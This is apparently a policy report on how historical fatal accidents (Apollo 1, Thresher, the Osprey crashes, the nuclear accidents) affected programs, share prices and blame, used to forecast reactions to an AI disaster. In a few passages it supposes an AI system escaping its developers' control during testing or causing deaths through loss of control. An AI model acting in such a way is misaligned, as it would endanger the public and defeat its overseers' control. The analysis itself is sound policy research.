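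The table covers accidents in several such programs. The halt is the time until the activity that led to the deaths resumed.

| Accident | Deaths | Length of halt | Main fixes | Change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 missile explosion, Soviet Union, 1960 | 92 by the official count | About three months | Control system and launch procedures | None |
| Submarine *Thresher*, 1963 | 129 | None, but the Navy limited how deep submarines could dive | SUBSAFE certification program | None |
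| Nuclear bomber collision over Palomares, Spain, 1966 | 7 | None, except over Spain | Changed routes | None |
| Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | 3 | 20 months | New hatch and far less flammable material | None |
| Nuclear bomber crash near Thule, Greenland, 1968 | 1 | Permanent | Armed bombers waited on the ground | Airborne patrols ended, but the bombers stayed |
| Space shuttle *Challenger*, 1986 | 7 | 32 months | Redesigned booster joints | Shuttles stopped launching commercial satellites |
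| Two V-22 Osprey crashes, 2000 | 23 | Two months, then 17 | Hydraulics, software and flight limits | None, but production slowed |
| Space shuttle *Columbia*, 2003 | 7 | Almost 30 months | Fuel tank insulation and inspections in orbit | Shuttles to retire, but crewed spaceflight continued |
| V-22 Osprey crash off Japan, 2023 | 8 | Over three months | Limits on distance from a landing site | None |

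None of these accidents made a government abandon the program's main purpose. But several of the halts were long, and two years without a new model would be a severe setback for an AI company. The comparison depends on how much work continued during the halts.

### Grounded crews, continuing development

On January 27, 1967, three Apollo 1 astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad, in a capsule filled with pure oxygen. The inner hatch took 90 seconds to open under ideal conditions, and the pressure of the fire made it impossible to open. According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, the agency's head, James Webb, said the accident was "not going to be permitted to stop the program."

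No astronaut flew on an Apollo mission until October 1968, but in the meantime NASA launched the Saturn V rocket for the first time and tested the lunar module in orbit, both without a crew. Nine months after crewed flights resumed, two astronauts walked on the Moon, meeting the deadline President Kennedy had set in 1961. The AI equivalent would be a long ban on releasing new models while their developer kept training and testing them.

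The shuttle accidents changed more. After *Challenger* broke up during launch, President Reagan stopped shuttles from carrying commercial satellites, and the Air Force moved most of its own satellites to uncrewed rockets. After *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, President George W. Bush announced that the shuttles would retire once they had finished building the International Space Station, and in the same speech he proposed a return to the Moon. The accidents helped end the shuttle program, but the United States kept its ambitions in space.

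The bomber crashes also ended one way of using a technology. From 1961, the United States kept B-52 bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) describes five crashes on these patrols. The fourth scattered plutonium around the Spanish village of Palomares and left a bomb in the Mediterranean for 80 days. The fifth spread radioactive debris over sea ice near the American base at Thule, and the patrols ended the next day.

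The first four crashes hadn't ended the patrols, although three of them killed more people than the fifth, at Thule. By 1966 the military was keeping only four armed bombers in the air, because it had more missiles and better warning of an attack. According to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), senior Pentagon officials had been trying to stop the patrols for years, and Thule gave them the opportunity. The crash sped up a change that was already under way, as Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power.

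### Why the programs continued

Rivalry is the most familiar explanation. The *Thresher* sank less than six months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when few people in Washington would have considered giving up nuclear submarines. The Soviet R-16 was an intercontinental missile meant to match American ones, and after it exploded, investigators recommended repairing the launch pad within 10 to 15 days. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that they hoped to resume tests the next month, but the next R-16 did not fly until February 1961.

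Rivalry also helped cause that accident. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* describes how Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, moved the first launch up by months to mark the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Exhausted workers repaired the missile while it was fully fueled, with about 250 people nearby. A switch setting started the second-stage engine on the pad, and Nedelin was among those killed. A government that hurries its AI developers because of a rival might likewise make an accident more likely and then refuse to slow down after it.

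But rivalry doesn't explain every case. No other country was racing to build anything like the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel it from 1989 to 1992, arguing that helicopters could do the same job, but Congress kept paying for it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *V-22 Osprey*, congressional sources accused Cheney of breaking the law by failing to develop the aircraft as Congress had directed.

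The Marine Corps backed the Osprey as its highest aviation priority, and the aircraft had two large manufacturers with factories in several states. One Osprey crashed in Arizona in April 2000, killing 19 people, and another crashed in North Carolina that December, killing four. According to *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft* (Bolkcom 2005), a review panel then found serious problems with safety, training and reliability, but nothing inherently wrong with the basic technology. It recommended cutting production to the "bare minimum" until engineers had fixed the aircraft. The Pentagon then asked for 12 Ospreys a year, about enough to keep the assembly lines and suppliers in business.

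That arrangement let the government respond to the crashes without losing the ability to build the aircraft. AI developers are even stronger sponsors in one respect, because they can pay for much of their research from revenue and private investment. A legislature could not stop them just by refusing to fund the next model.

Money already spent also protects a program. By 2004 Congress had provided $16.4 billion for the Osprey, out of an estimated total of $48 billion. Such spending can be a legitimate reason to continue, since a half-finished aircraft costs less to complete than a new one costs to develop, although economists advise ignoring the sunk cost itself because no decision can recover it. Users also come to depend on a completed program. When the Marines received their last Osprey in July 2026, a general said that commanders now plan operations assuming Ospreys will be available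 (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*). The Marines intend to fly the aircraft until 2055.

Secrecy can prevent a political reaction. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised other victims' families to give the same explanation. An Italian news agency reported the explosion within two months, according to The Space Review, but the Soviet press did not publish a full account until 1989. The United States was much more open about Palomares, partly because journalists were watching the search. Even so, Air Force press officers spoke of "the thing that is not a bomb" to avoid admitting that a nuclear weapon was missing.

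A government or company could not hide an AI disaster that killed people in public, but it might be able to hide a loss of control during an internal test, which could be the most informative warning about frontier development. A near miss can focus attention by Birkland's definition, but only if the public hears of it.

### From whether to how

Investigators usually ask why a particular machine failed and how to prevent the same failure. The engineers who understand the technology well enough to investigate it also tend to believe in it. Even if the investigation is independent and thorough, by the time it ends politicians are debating a list of repairs rather than whether to continue the program.

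The inquiry into the *Thresher* is probably the best example of this process working well. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) explains that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. Workers had tested 145 of them during its last shipyard stay, but only so far as testing did not delay the ship. Of those, 14% were substandard, which implied more than 400 weak joints in total. The Navy believes that at least one burst and flooded the engine room, and that ice then blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

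The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. The program requires documentary proof that every part needed to keep water out, or to recover from flooding, meets the Navy's standards. A separate office audits the work, and a submarine cannot go to sea without certification. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine. It lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, the uncertified *Scorpion* in 1968. SUBSAFE can't account for the whole improvement, because most of the earlier losses came before or during the Second World War, when submarines were far more primitive.

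According to NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), the investigators of the *Columbia* accident recommended SUBSAFE to NASA as one of three models. It would also be a good example to follow for AI. A company could have to show evidence that a model is safe to an office that does not report to the people responsible for the launch date. But SUBSAFE never covered whether the Navy should build faster, deeper-diving submarines, and an AI version would probably not cover whether a company should train more capable models.

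The Osprey shows how the same process can fail. In 2023 and 2024, the Marines' and Air Force's rates of serious Osprey accidents were 36% to 88% above their earlier averages. According to a federal auditor's testimony, *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), 28 known risks specific to the aircraft remained unresolved in June 2025, and half were more than about nine years old. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counts 65 deaths in Osprey accidents since development began. In December 2025, the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2025), nevertheless reaffirmed that the aircraft was fit to fly and listed 32 improvements.

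A program can resume before investigators find the exact cause of an accident. They never identified what ignited the Apollo 1 fire, and the Navy cannot be certain why the *Thresher* sank. In both cases, investigators found so many faults that fixing them all seemed good enough. After an AI accident, a developer might add monitoring, restrict the model's access to the internet and retrain it, without knowing why it had acted as it did. These measures could help a great deal, but they would be harder to verify than a new spacecraft hatch, because a model that behaves well in a test may still behave differently elsewhere.

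### Accidents that did change the course of research

Some accidents have ended a technology or redirected research on it, even when they killed few people. On May 6, 1937, the German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. Commercial passenger flights on hydrogen airships ended almost immediately. Helium would have been much safer, but the United States controlled nearly all of the world's supply and refused to sell it to Nazi Germany after the annexation of Austria in 1938. Airplanes were already replacing airships, and Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat in 1939.

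Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mostly controlled liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial in September 1999 after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an engineered virus intended to carry a working gene into his cells. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had broken safety rules and stopped the human gene therapy trials at their institute. Regulators tightened monitoring across the field, and many investors and researchers left it. Other researchers switched to viruses that provoked a weaker immune response. In December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death, the FDA approved the first US gene therapy for an inherited disease.

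The closest precedent for a halt to frontier AI development is a 2014 pause in American federal funding for some virus research, which followed laboratory accidents that killed nobody. That year, government laboratories may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, sent out a flu sample contaminated with a much more dangerous strain, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. In October the White House paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such research alters a pathogen in ways that could make it deadlier or more contagious. Officials also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily.

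The 2014 pause restricted experiments rather than a product. It was fairly weak, because the government later let about half of the affected projects continue. It ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025, so the policy returned after several years, as Germany's nuclear phaseout did. The 2014 pause was easy to impose because the government was paying for the research, only a few laboratories did it, and some prominent scientists wanted it to stop. An AI developer with its own money would be harder to stop in this way.

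The Castle Bravo nuclear test led to the most durable change. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The accident started an international campaign against nuclear testing, but the United States exploded another hydrogen bomb at Bikini before the end of March.

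The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1963, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Castle Bravo was one of several causes, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was probably a more immediate one. The treaty has lasted more than 60 years and spared the public a lot of radioactive fallout. But it allowed underground tests, so weapons development continued. The United States has conducted more nuclear tests since the treaty than before it.

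### Substitutes and rivals

The clearest difference between the technologies that accidents ended and those that survived is whether a substitute existed. Travelers could take ocean liners or, soon afterward, airplanes instead of airships. Missiles could do most of what the airborne bombers did, and rockets could launch satellites without the shuttle. Weapons designers could test underground. By contrast, nothing else could do the work of a nuclear submarine in 1963 or land astronauts on the Moon by 1970. The same difference helps explain why Germany could close its nuclear power plants more easily than France could.

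A program can survive fatal accidents even when a substitute exists, as the Osprey did. Helicopters could do much of its work, but they were slower and had a shorter range, and the Osprey's sponsors wanted the better aircraft. A program seems most vulnerable when people can do without it and nobody powerful insists on keeping it.

Rivalry made a halt less likely, but it did not rule out an agreement. The test ban bound both superpowers, let both keep testing underground, and was fairly easy to verify because atmospheric tests spread radioactive debris that other countries could detect. Training an AI model leaves no comparable debris, and although the large data centers it needs are visible, an outsider cannot easily tell from their size or electricity use whether they are training a new model or running an old one.

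Most businesses could manage with today's AI models, but an army or intelligence agency might not if it expected a rival to have better ones. A lasting national halt to frontier training is therefore unlikely while the United States and China each expect the other to continue. A limit that applied to both would be more plausible, especially if it left their security agencies some way to keep developing models. It might ban the release of powerful models but allow training in guarded facilities, much as the 1963 test ban treaty allowed nuclear tests underground.

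### Survivors and bystanders

This history may be skewed because it consists largely of programs that survived. People may call a program strategic partly because its government refused to abandon it. In the 1920s, for example, Britain built the airship R101 to connect its empire. It crashed in France in October 1930, killing 48 people, including the minister responsible for aviation. The government then gave up its airship program and sold a second airship, the R100, for scrap, even though the R100 had recently flown to Canada and back.

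A list of Britain's strategic technologies in 1929 could reasonably have included airships. The objection is therefore valid against any calculation of how often such programs survive, and "rarely" is a judgment based on a small and uneven set of cases. The explanations for why programs survive are less affected. Webb's determination to continue, the Marines' support for the Osprey and the Soviet plan to resume tests within weeks are all documented, and the R101 also fits the pattern, since Britain could use ships and airplanes instead.

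Another objection is that almost all the people killed in the accidents in the table were working for the programs or traveling as service members. "We're in a risky business," the astronaut Gus Grissom said a few weeks before he died in the Apollo 1 fire, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history. A tribute in the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN 593)* says the men aboard "gave their lives to insure the survival of our way of life." Politicians could not say that about hospital patients or airline passengers killed by an AI system they had never agreed to test.

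An AI disaster could also kill people in dozens of countries whose governments have no stake in the company responsible. Those governments might react as Spain and Denmark did after the bomber crashes. Spain refused to allow nuclear flights over its territory again, and Denmark insisted that the United States consult it before flying nuclear weapons over Greenland or storing them there. Neither country could make the United States give up its bombers. A country without a frontier developer could ban a foreign model from its hospitals and offices, but it would need the cooperation of the United States or China to stop the developer from training the next one.

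Harm to bystanders is a good reason to expect a stronger and more international reaction than most of these accidents caused. It is a weaker reason to expect an end to frontier development, since the largest nuclear explosion in history took place during the nine years between Castle Bravo and the test ban. None of the accidents in the table killed more than 129 people, so they are weak evidence of how governments would react to an AI disaster that killed 100,000.

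An AI disaster caused by loss of control could also weaken the argument for building the technology before a rival does. Governments kept building missiles and submarines after fatal accidents because they expected to be able to control the repaired versions. If investigators could not explain how to keep a more capable AI system under control, building one first would be much less of an advantage, and a rival's system would endanger the rival too. Leaders might not accept this, because each side could hope its own engineers would solve the problem in time.

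## How investors react to disasters and to the threat of regulation

Private investors pay for much of frontier AI development, so a disaster could slow it even if no government acted. Share prices are also useful evidence about politics because they move within minutes, while laws take months. If shares fall in companies that had nothing to do with an accident, investors may be expecting new rules for the whole industry.

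Share prices reflect expected profits, and a restriction does not always reduce profits. A licensing rule that kept out new competitors might make the largest AI developers more valuable. A halt to training might raise some companies' profits for a year or two, because they would not be paying to train the next model.

### Measuring an abnormal return

An event study measures how far a share price moved beyond what the general market explains. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of an accident, the shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 6% instead, the abnormal return is −6% − (−1.2%) = −4.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

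Whether a fall of 4.8% means anything depends on how much the shares normally move for reasons unrelated to the market. If those movements have a standard deviation of 2% a day, a fall that large would rarely happen by chance. If the standard deviation is 5%, it would be common. Studying many companies in one industry adds less information than their number suggests, because their shares tend to rise and fall together. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012), a study of the Fukushima accident, found an average correlation of 0.72 between the movements of Japan's nuclear utilities that the market did not explain. With a correlation that high, nine companies provide about as much information as one or two independent ones.

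The method also can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive on the same day, and it misses news that investors already expected.

After a disaster at one company, its competitors' shares may fall because investors expect the whole industry to suffer, which economists call contagion, or rise because investors expect customers to switch to them. Lang and Stulz (1992) measured both effects after large American bankruptcies. Competitors lost about 1% of their value on average, and more in industries with a lot of debt. In industries with few companies and little debt, competitors gained.

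Frontier AI has some features of both kinds of industry. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so one developer's disaster might help the others. But many of the companies that build and rent out data centers have borrowed heavily, which makes contagion more likely among them.

### Nuclear accidents

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is the classic case of contagion. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) studied 83 American electric utilities. According to the summary in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005), the utilities' shares had lost an average of 4% relative to the market five weeks after the accident. Shares of utilities with at least 20% nuclear capacity had lost 6.6%, and those of utilities with reactors from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's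 had lost 6.9%.

*An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) found almost no contagion to other utilities, using weekly returns for 60 weeks before and after the accident. The abnormal returns of 17 nuclear utilities added up to roughly zero, as did those of 28 utilities without reactors. Only the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, lost heavily, and even that loss was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for changes in the shares' risk.

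This last result reflects the weakness of the test more than the effect of the accident. The owner cut its dividend and warned shareholders that it might go bankrupt, so a method that can't detect the owner's loss would also miss a 4% fall at other companies. The contagion was probably real but modest, and it is harder to detect in studies that cover longer periods.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident is better evidence about expected regulation, because the Soviet reactor had a different design from nearly all American ones and its failure revealed little about their safety. Aktar measured the abnormal returns of 99 American utilities in the first few days after the news:

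| Utilities | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| No nuclear capacity | −0.2% |
| Over 40% nuclear capacity | −2.6% |
| Building a nuclear plant | −4.5% |
| Already in trouble with regulators over a plant | −5.6% |

The companies with the most reactors lost less than those that still needed regulators' approval, for example to start up a new plant or to charge customers for its cost. These groups overlap, but construction and regulatory trouble each predicted a loss of about two percentage points when Aktar controlled for the other and for nuclear capacity. The number of people living near a company's plants made no significant difference. If this pattern held for AI, a foreign accident would hurt companies waiting for permits more than companies with finished data centers and established products.

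After Fukushima, Ferstl and colleagues compared utilities in four countries. They estimated normal returns from three years of earlier data, then measured abnormal returns in the first week of trading after the accident and in the following four weeks.

| Country | Nuclear utilities | First week | Next four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | −9.9% | −15.3% |
| Germany | 2 | −6.4% | +1.2% |
| France | 1 | −6.3% | +3.7% |
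| United States | 17 | −3.2% | +1.3% |

The Japanese losses were highly significant, the German and French losses were marginally significant, and the American loss was not significant. Excluding the owner of the Fukushima plant, the Japanese loss in the first week was 3.0%. Eight German renewable energy companies gained an average of 40% in that week, then lost part of that gain. Investors must have expected a change in energy policy, because physical damage in Japan can't explain why German solar companies became more valuable.

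In *How policy changes affect shareholder wealth*, Betzer, Doumet and Rinne (2013) go further and conclude that Germany's policy response, not the disaster itself, reduced the value of energy companies there. This is hard to establish because Germany announced its moratorium on the first trading day after the weekend in which the scale of the accident became clear. The French utility also lost about as much in the first week as the German ones, although France did not close any reactors. Its investors may have feared a policy change that never came, or decided that nuclear power was riskier than they had thought.

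### Oil, chemicals and aircraft

BP's American shares lost more than half their value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. They fell 15% on June 1, 2010, the first trading day after the government ordered a drilling moratorium. But an attempt to plug the well had failed over the weekend, and the government announced a criminal investigation the same day the shares fell, so the fall can't be attributed to the moratorium. By the end of the year, the well was sealed and the moratorium was over, but the shares were still about a quarter below their price before the explosion. Most of this lasting loss probably reflected what BP would have to pay for the spill, since the moratorium applied equally to its competitors.

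Ordinary industrial accidents have much smaller effects. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examines 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value within two days. Shareholders lost more when there were more casualties, and a release of toxic chemicals added about $1 billion to the loss.

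Investors react similarly to air crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that a US airline lost about 1% of its value after it had a fatal crash. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) found both of the effects that Lang and Stulz described among other airlines. Those that flew many of the same routes did relatively well, apparently because passengers switched to them, while those with little overlap tended to lose value. An AI accident might likewise benefit a developer with a close substitute for the failed model and hurt other companies that depend on public trust in AI.

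The Boeing 737 MAX shows how investors can price in regulation before the regulator acts. After the second of two fatal crashes, on March 10, 2019, Boeing's shares fell by about 5% on the first trading day and 6% on the second, as China and then Europe grounded the aircraft. The United States grounded it on the third day, and the shares hardly moved. An event study of the American order alone would therefore show almost no loss for Boeing, although the grounding lasted 20 months. Shares in Airbus, its only large competitor, rose by more than 50% in 2019, while Boeing's ended the year about where they had started.

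These cases suggest that the company responsible for an accident loses value mainly through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and that its competitors lose value mainly when investors expect new rules or a general loss of trust. A large fall in share prices across the AI industry after one developer's disaster would therefore be an early sign, though not proof, that investors expect regulation.

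A share price can stay down for years even if investors expect a restriction to be temporary. If a three-year rule will cost a company $1 billion a year, its value should fall by almost $3 billion on the day investors learn of it, then recover gradually as the company pays those costs. A quicker recovery can mean that the rule turned out weaker than expected, or only that something else went well. Most event studies end after a few days or weeks, so they provide little evidence about how long restrictions last.

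### The sell-off of November 5, 2026

The sharpest one-day fall in AI shares in 2026 followed an election rather than an accident. On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress and several important governorships. Two days later, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its largest one-day loss since April 2025. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) quotes an investment manager who mentioned fears of more AI regulation and of resistance to building data centers.

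A law on testing or releasing models would mainly affect the companies that develop them, while limits on data centers would first hurt the companies that supply chips, electricity and rented computing. The table shows how far some prices fell on November 5. Most of the figures come from The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

| Company or index | Main connection to AI | Fall |
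|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | 17% |
| Nebius | Rents out AI computing | 15% |
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI computing | 10% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 9% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | 7.4% |
| S&P 500 | Index of 500 large American companies | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and AI products | 3.6% |
| Alphabet | Develops Google's Gemini models | 2.2% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing and AI products | 2.2% |

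Alphabet, which trains frontier models, fell half as much as the S&P 500. The pattern was similar the day before, November 4. The power company Vistra fell 14% and the data-center supplier Vertiv fell 13%, while some of the largest technology companies rose (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*).

The election results also revealed more about data centers than about AI rules. Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, reports that voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers and supported some restriction in all but one. The next governor of Texas had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In *Newsweek*'s ratings of members of Congress, the parties differed significantly over data centers but scored fairly similarly in several other areas of AI policy.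 A change in party control of Congress therefore gave investors less reason to expect new rules on models.

Fear for data-center construction was probably the main cause of the losses, but the prices are also consistent with some fear of AI rules. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so even a strict law on AI models might not reduce its value much. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend far more on AI, had no publicly traded shares. A limit on training would also reduce demand for chips, so it could cause some of the same losses as a limit on construction.

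An event study of the election would face further problems:

- The results were known on November 4, when the S&P 500 rose 1.6%. A study of that day alone would find that the election raised share prices, while one that covered both days would find a fall of about 3%.
- AI companies make up a large part of the market, so subtracting the market's fall also removes part of the effect. A share that usually moved twice as much as the S&P 500 would have been expected to fall 8.8% on November 5, which would leave almost nothing abnormal about Nvidia's 9%.
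- There was other bad news. Almazora (2026), in *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections*, mentions disappointing sales at the chip company Qualcomm and hints of higher interest rates.
- AI shares were already falling. The Nasdaq had lost about 7% between its record on October 6 and the day before the sell-off.

Stock prices recovered quickly at first. By November 11, the S&P 500 had nearly made up its loss, and CoreWeave rose 24.7% that day (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). No state had dropped its plans to restrict data centers, so investors had probably either overreacted or decided that the restrictions would be weaker than they had feared.

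Prices then swung on other news. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the main index of chip companies rose 14% on November 23, when Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, and fell almost 8% the next day. On December 4 the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, about half a percent below its level after the sell-off. *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (Xinhua, 2026) links that day's fall to OpenAI's disappointing revenue and Nvidia's problems. A month after the election, the Nasdaq no longer showed how much of the political shock remained.

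OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026, of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a closer parallel to an AI disaster. Investors' reaction is hard to measure because they could not trade OpenAI's shares, and many large technology companies publish quarterly results in late July, which move their share prices for other reasons. Later figures set loose limits on the reaction. According to Ehsan's ranking, the chip index's four worst days of the year up to November 24 were all in June and November, so it did not fall by as much as 8% on any day in July. The Nasdaq reached a record in October, so it recovered any loss within eleven weeks. A fall of several percent after the disclosure would be consistent with both facts.

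### How a fall in share prices could slow training

A lower share price matters when a company needs to raise money, though it does not directly take away money the company already has. AI companies need to raise a lot for chips and data centers, so a disaster could slow training by making it harder for them to borrow, sell shares or get computing contracts.

Borrowing is the most immediate problem for neoclouds, companies like CoreWeave and Nebius that build data centers partly with borrowed money and rent them to AI developers and larger cloud companies. Lenders can insure against a borrower's default with a contract called a credit default swap. On November 5, the price of this insurance for CoreWeave reached a record 12.7% a year, or about $1.27 million to insure $10 million of debt. If lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, that price would imply roughly a one-in-five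 chance of default each year. Lenders probably expected a lower chance, because the price also includes compensation for bearing the risk. Even so, a company in that position would have to pay very high interest on new loans, if it could get them.

Selling shares also becomes more expensive. A developer worth $400 billion can raise $20 billion by selling new shares equal to about 5% of the company. If its value halves, it has to sell about 9% to raise the same amount, and existing shareholders may prefer to delay the next data center. Companies planning to go public may have to wait. The Straits Times reported that some analysts wondered whether the sell-off would affect the timing of Anthropic's planned share sale.

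Computing contracts spread these problems from one company to another. If a developer has agreed to rent a data center in 2028 and lenders refuse to fund its construction, the developer will have fewer chips than it planned for, even if its own finances are sound. A developer's problems can also affect its suppliers. When reports in early December put OpenAI's annualized revenue nearly 20% below its internal target, shares in Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

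If a government banned the sale of AI agents after a disaster, the shares of developers' suppliers would probably fall, lenders would charge higher interest, and companies would delay or cancel some new data centers. A ban on release could therefore slow frontier development by more than the lost sales alone would.

The effect would be slow because existing data centers would keep running, and a developer with fewer customers could use some of the idle chips for training. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in November that possible construction pauses endangered about 30% of the American data-center capacity expected to open in 2028. The largest losses might come years after the event that caused them, as with oil production in the Gulf of Mexico.

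A financial shock would also affect AI companies unevenly. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft can pay for much of their construction with profits from other businesses, while neoclouds and independent developers rely more on outside money. A shock might therefore concentrate frontier development among fewer companies without slowing the leaders much. It could also make development less safe if a company short of money rushed a model to market or cut research that brought in no revenue.

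Governments could counteract the shock, as the United States did when it rescued the airlines after September 11. Investors could also start lending again without waiting for a legislature to repeal a law. If a neocloud went bankrupt, a richer company could buy its chips and buildings cheaply and use them to train its next model.

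## Who is blamed when an AI system causes harm

Investors and politicians have to decide whether a disaster reflects on one company or an industry, and their decision depends largely on whom people blame. After an AI disaster, people could blame the model's developer, its deployer, the user who gave it instructions, or even the victim, such as a bank with poor security. Some would blame the AI system itself. People would have reason to favor different remedies depending on whom they blamed.

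| Target of blame | Likely remedy | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| User | Prosecution; identity checks for other users | Almost none |
| Victim | Less compensation; stricter security requirements | Almost none |
| Deployer | Damages; a suspended permit; rules on use | Little |
| Developer, for carelessness | Damages; safety tests before release | Some cost and delay |
| The model's abilities | Limits on training or internal use | Possibly large |

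A developer accused of carelessness can promise to take more care with its next model. That promise is less reassuring if people think the model's capabilities made it dangerous, since the next one will probably be more capable.

### Experiments on blame

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented lawsuits over AI. Each person judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of a company's data. They divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.

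About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They did so in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted data, but in only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. People may be more willing to blame a system that does the damage itself than one a criminal uses as a tool. But the cases also differed in other ways, including whether the deployer had helped cause the harm, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

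The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again without it. Three people who had given identical first answers about the manuscript went in different directions:

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One person's second answer: the deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
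| Another's: everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's: the victim and user take more | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 left the victim, the user or both with more fault than if the deployer had taken on the AI's whole share. In 26 of 95 judgments, at least one of the two received more fault than a proportional increase would have given them. The second measure is better evidence that people are lenient toward companies, though in some of those 26 cases people may just have answered a little differently the second time.

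Courts and legislatures can change who is liable when an AI system causes harm. If a court treated an AI system like an employee, the deployer would take on all of the system's fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users "jointly and severally" liable, which would let a victim collect full damages from any one of them. From December 9, 2026, the European Union makes companies liable for harm from defective AI products even if nobody proves they were careless. Such rules help victims get paid, but companies that can afford the damages remain free to train new models.

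The researchers also did not ask about the developer and the deployer separately, because they expect companies to divide responsibility in their contracts. The experiment therefore can't show how often people would blame the company that trained the model for an AI failure at a hospital or bank.

In one experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), about 400 people judged how much to blame an AI system and its developer. The system helped decide which patients should get medical care first. Participants who did not mention the developer or user when explaining their judgments blamed the AI more, a difference that accounted for about 8% of the variation in blame that other factors did not explain. Those who did mention them blamed the developer more, but that difference accounted for only about 1%. Drawing attention to the people behind a system may therefore reduce blame on the AI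 without adding much blame on its developer. But participants chose what to mention, so the blame they assigned may have influenced their explanations rather than the other way around.

Nguyen and colleagues review earlier research, which had mixed results. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated one less. Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in every situation they tested. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more. The public would probably support a politician who wanted to make a developer pay after a disaster.

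All this research concerns fairly small harms, and it measures blame rather than support for restrictions. Very few experiments describe an AI disaster to people and then ask whether they would support a pause in development. Ordinary polling is the best substitute, but it provides only a baseline. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, and 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." People tend to agree with statements in polls, so real support was probably lower. Even so, a disaster might mainly make existing supporters of regulation care enough to vote on the issue, rather than create new supporters.

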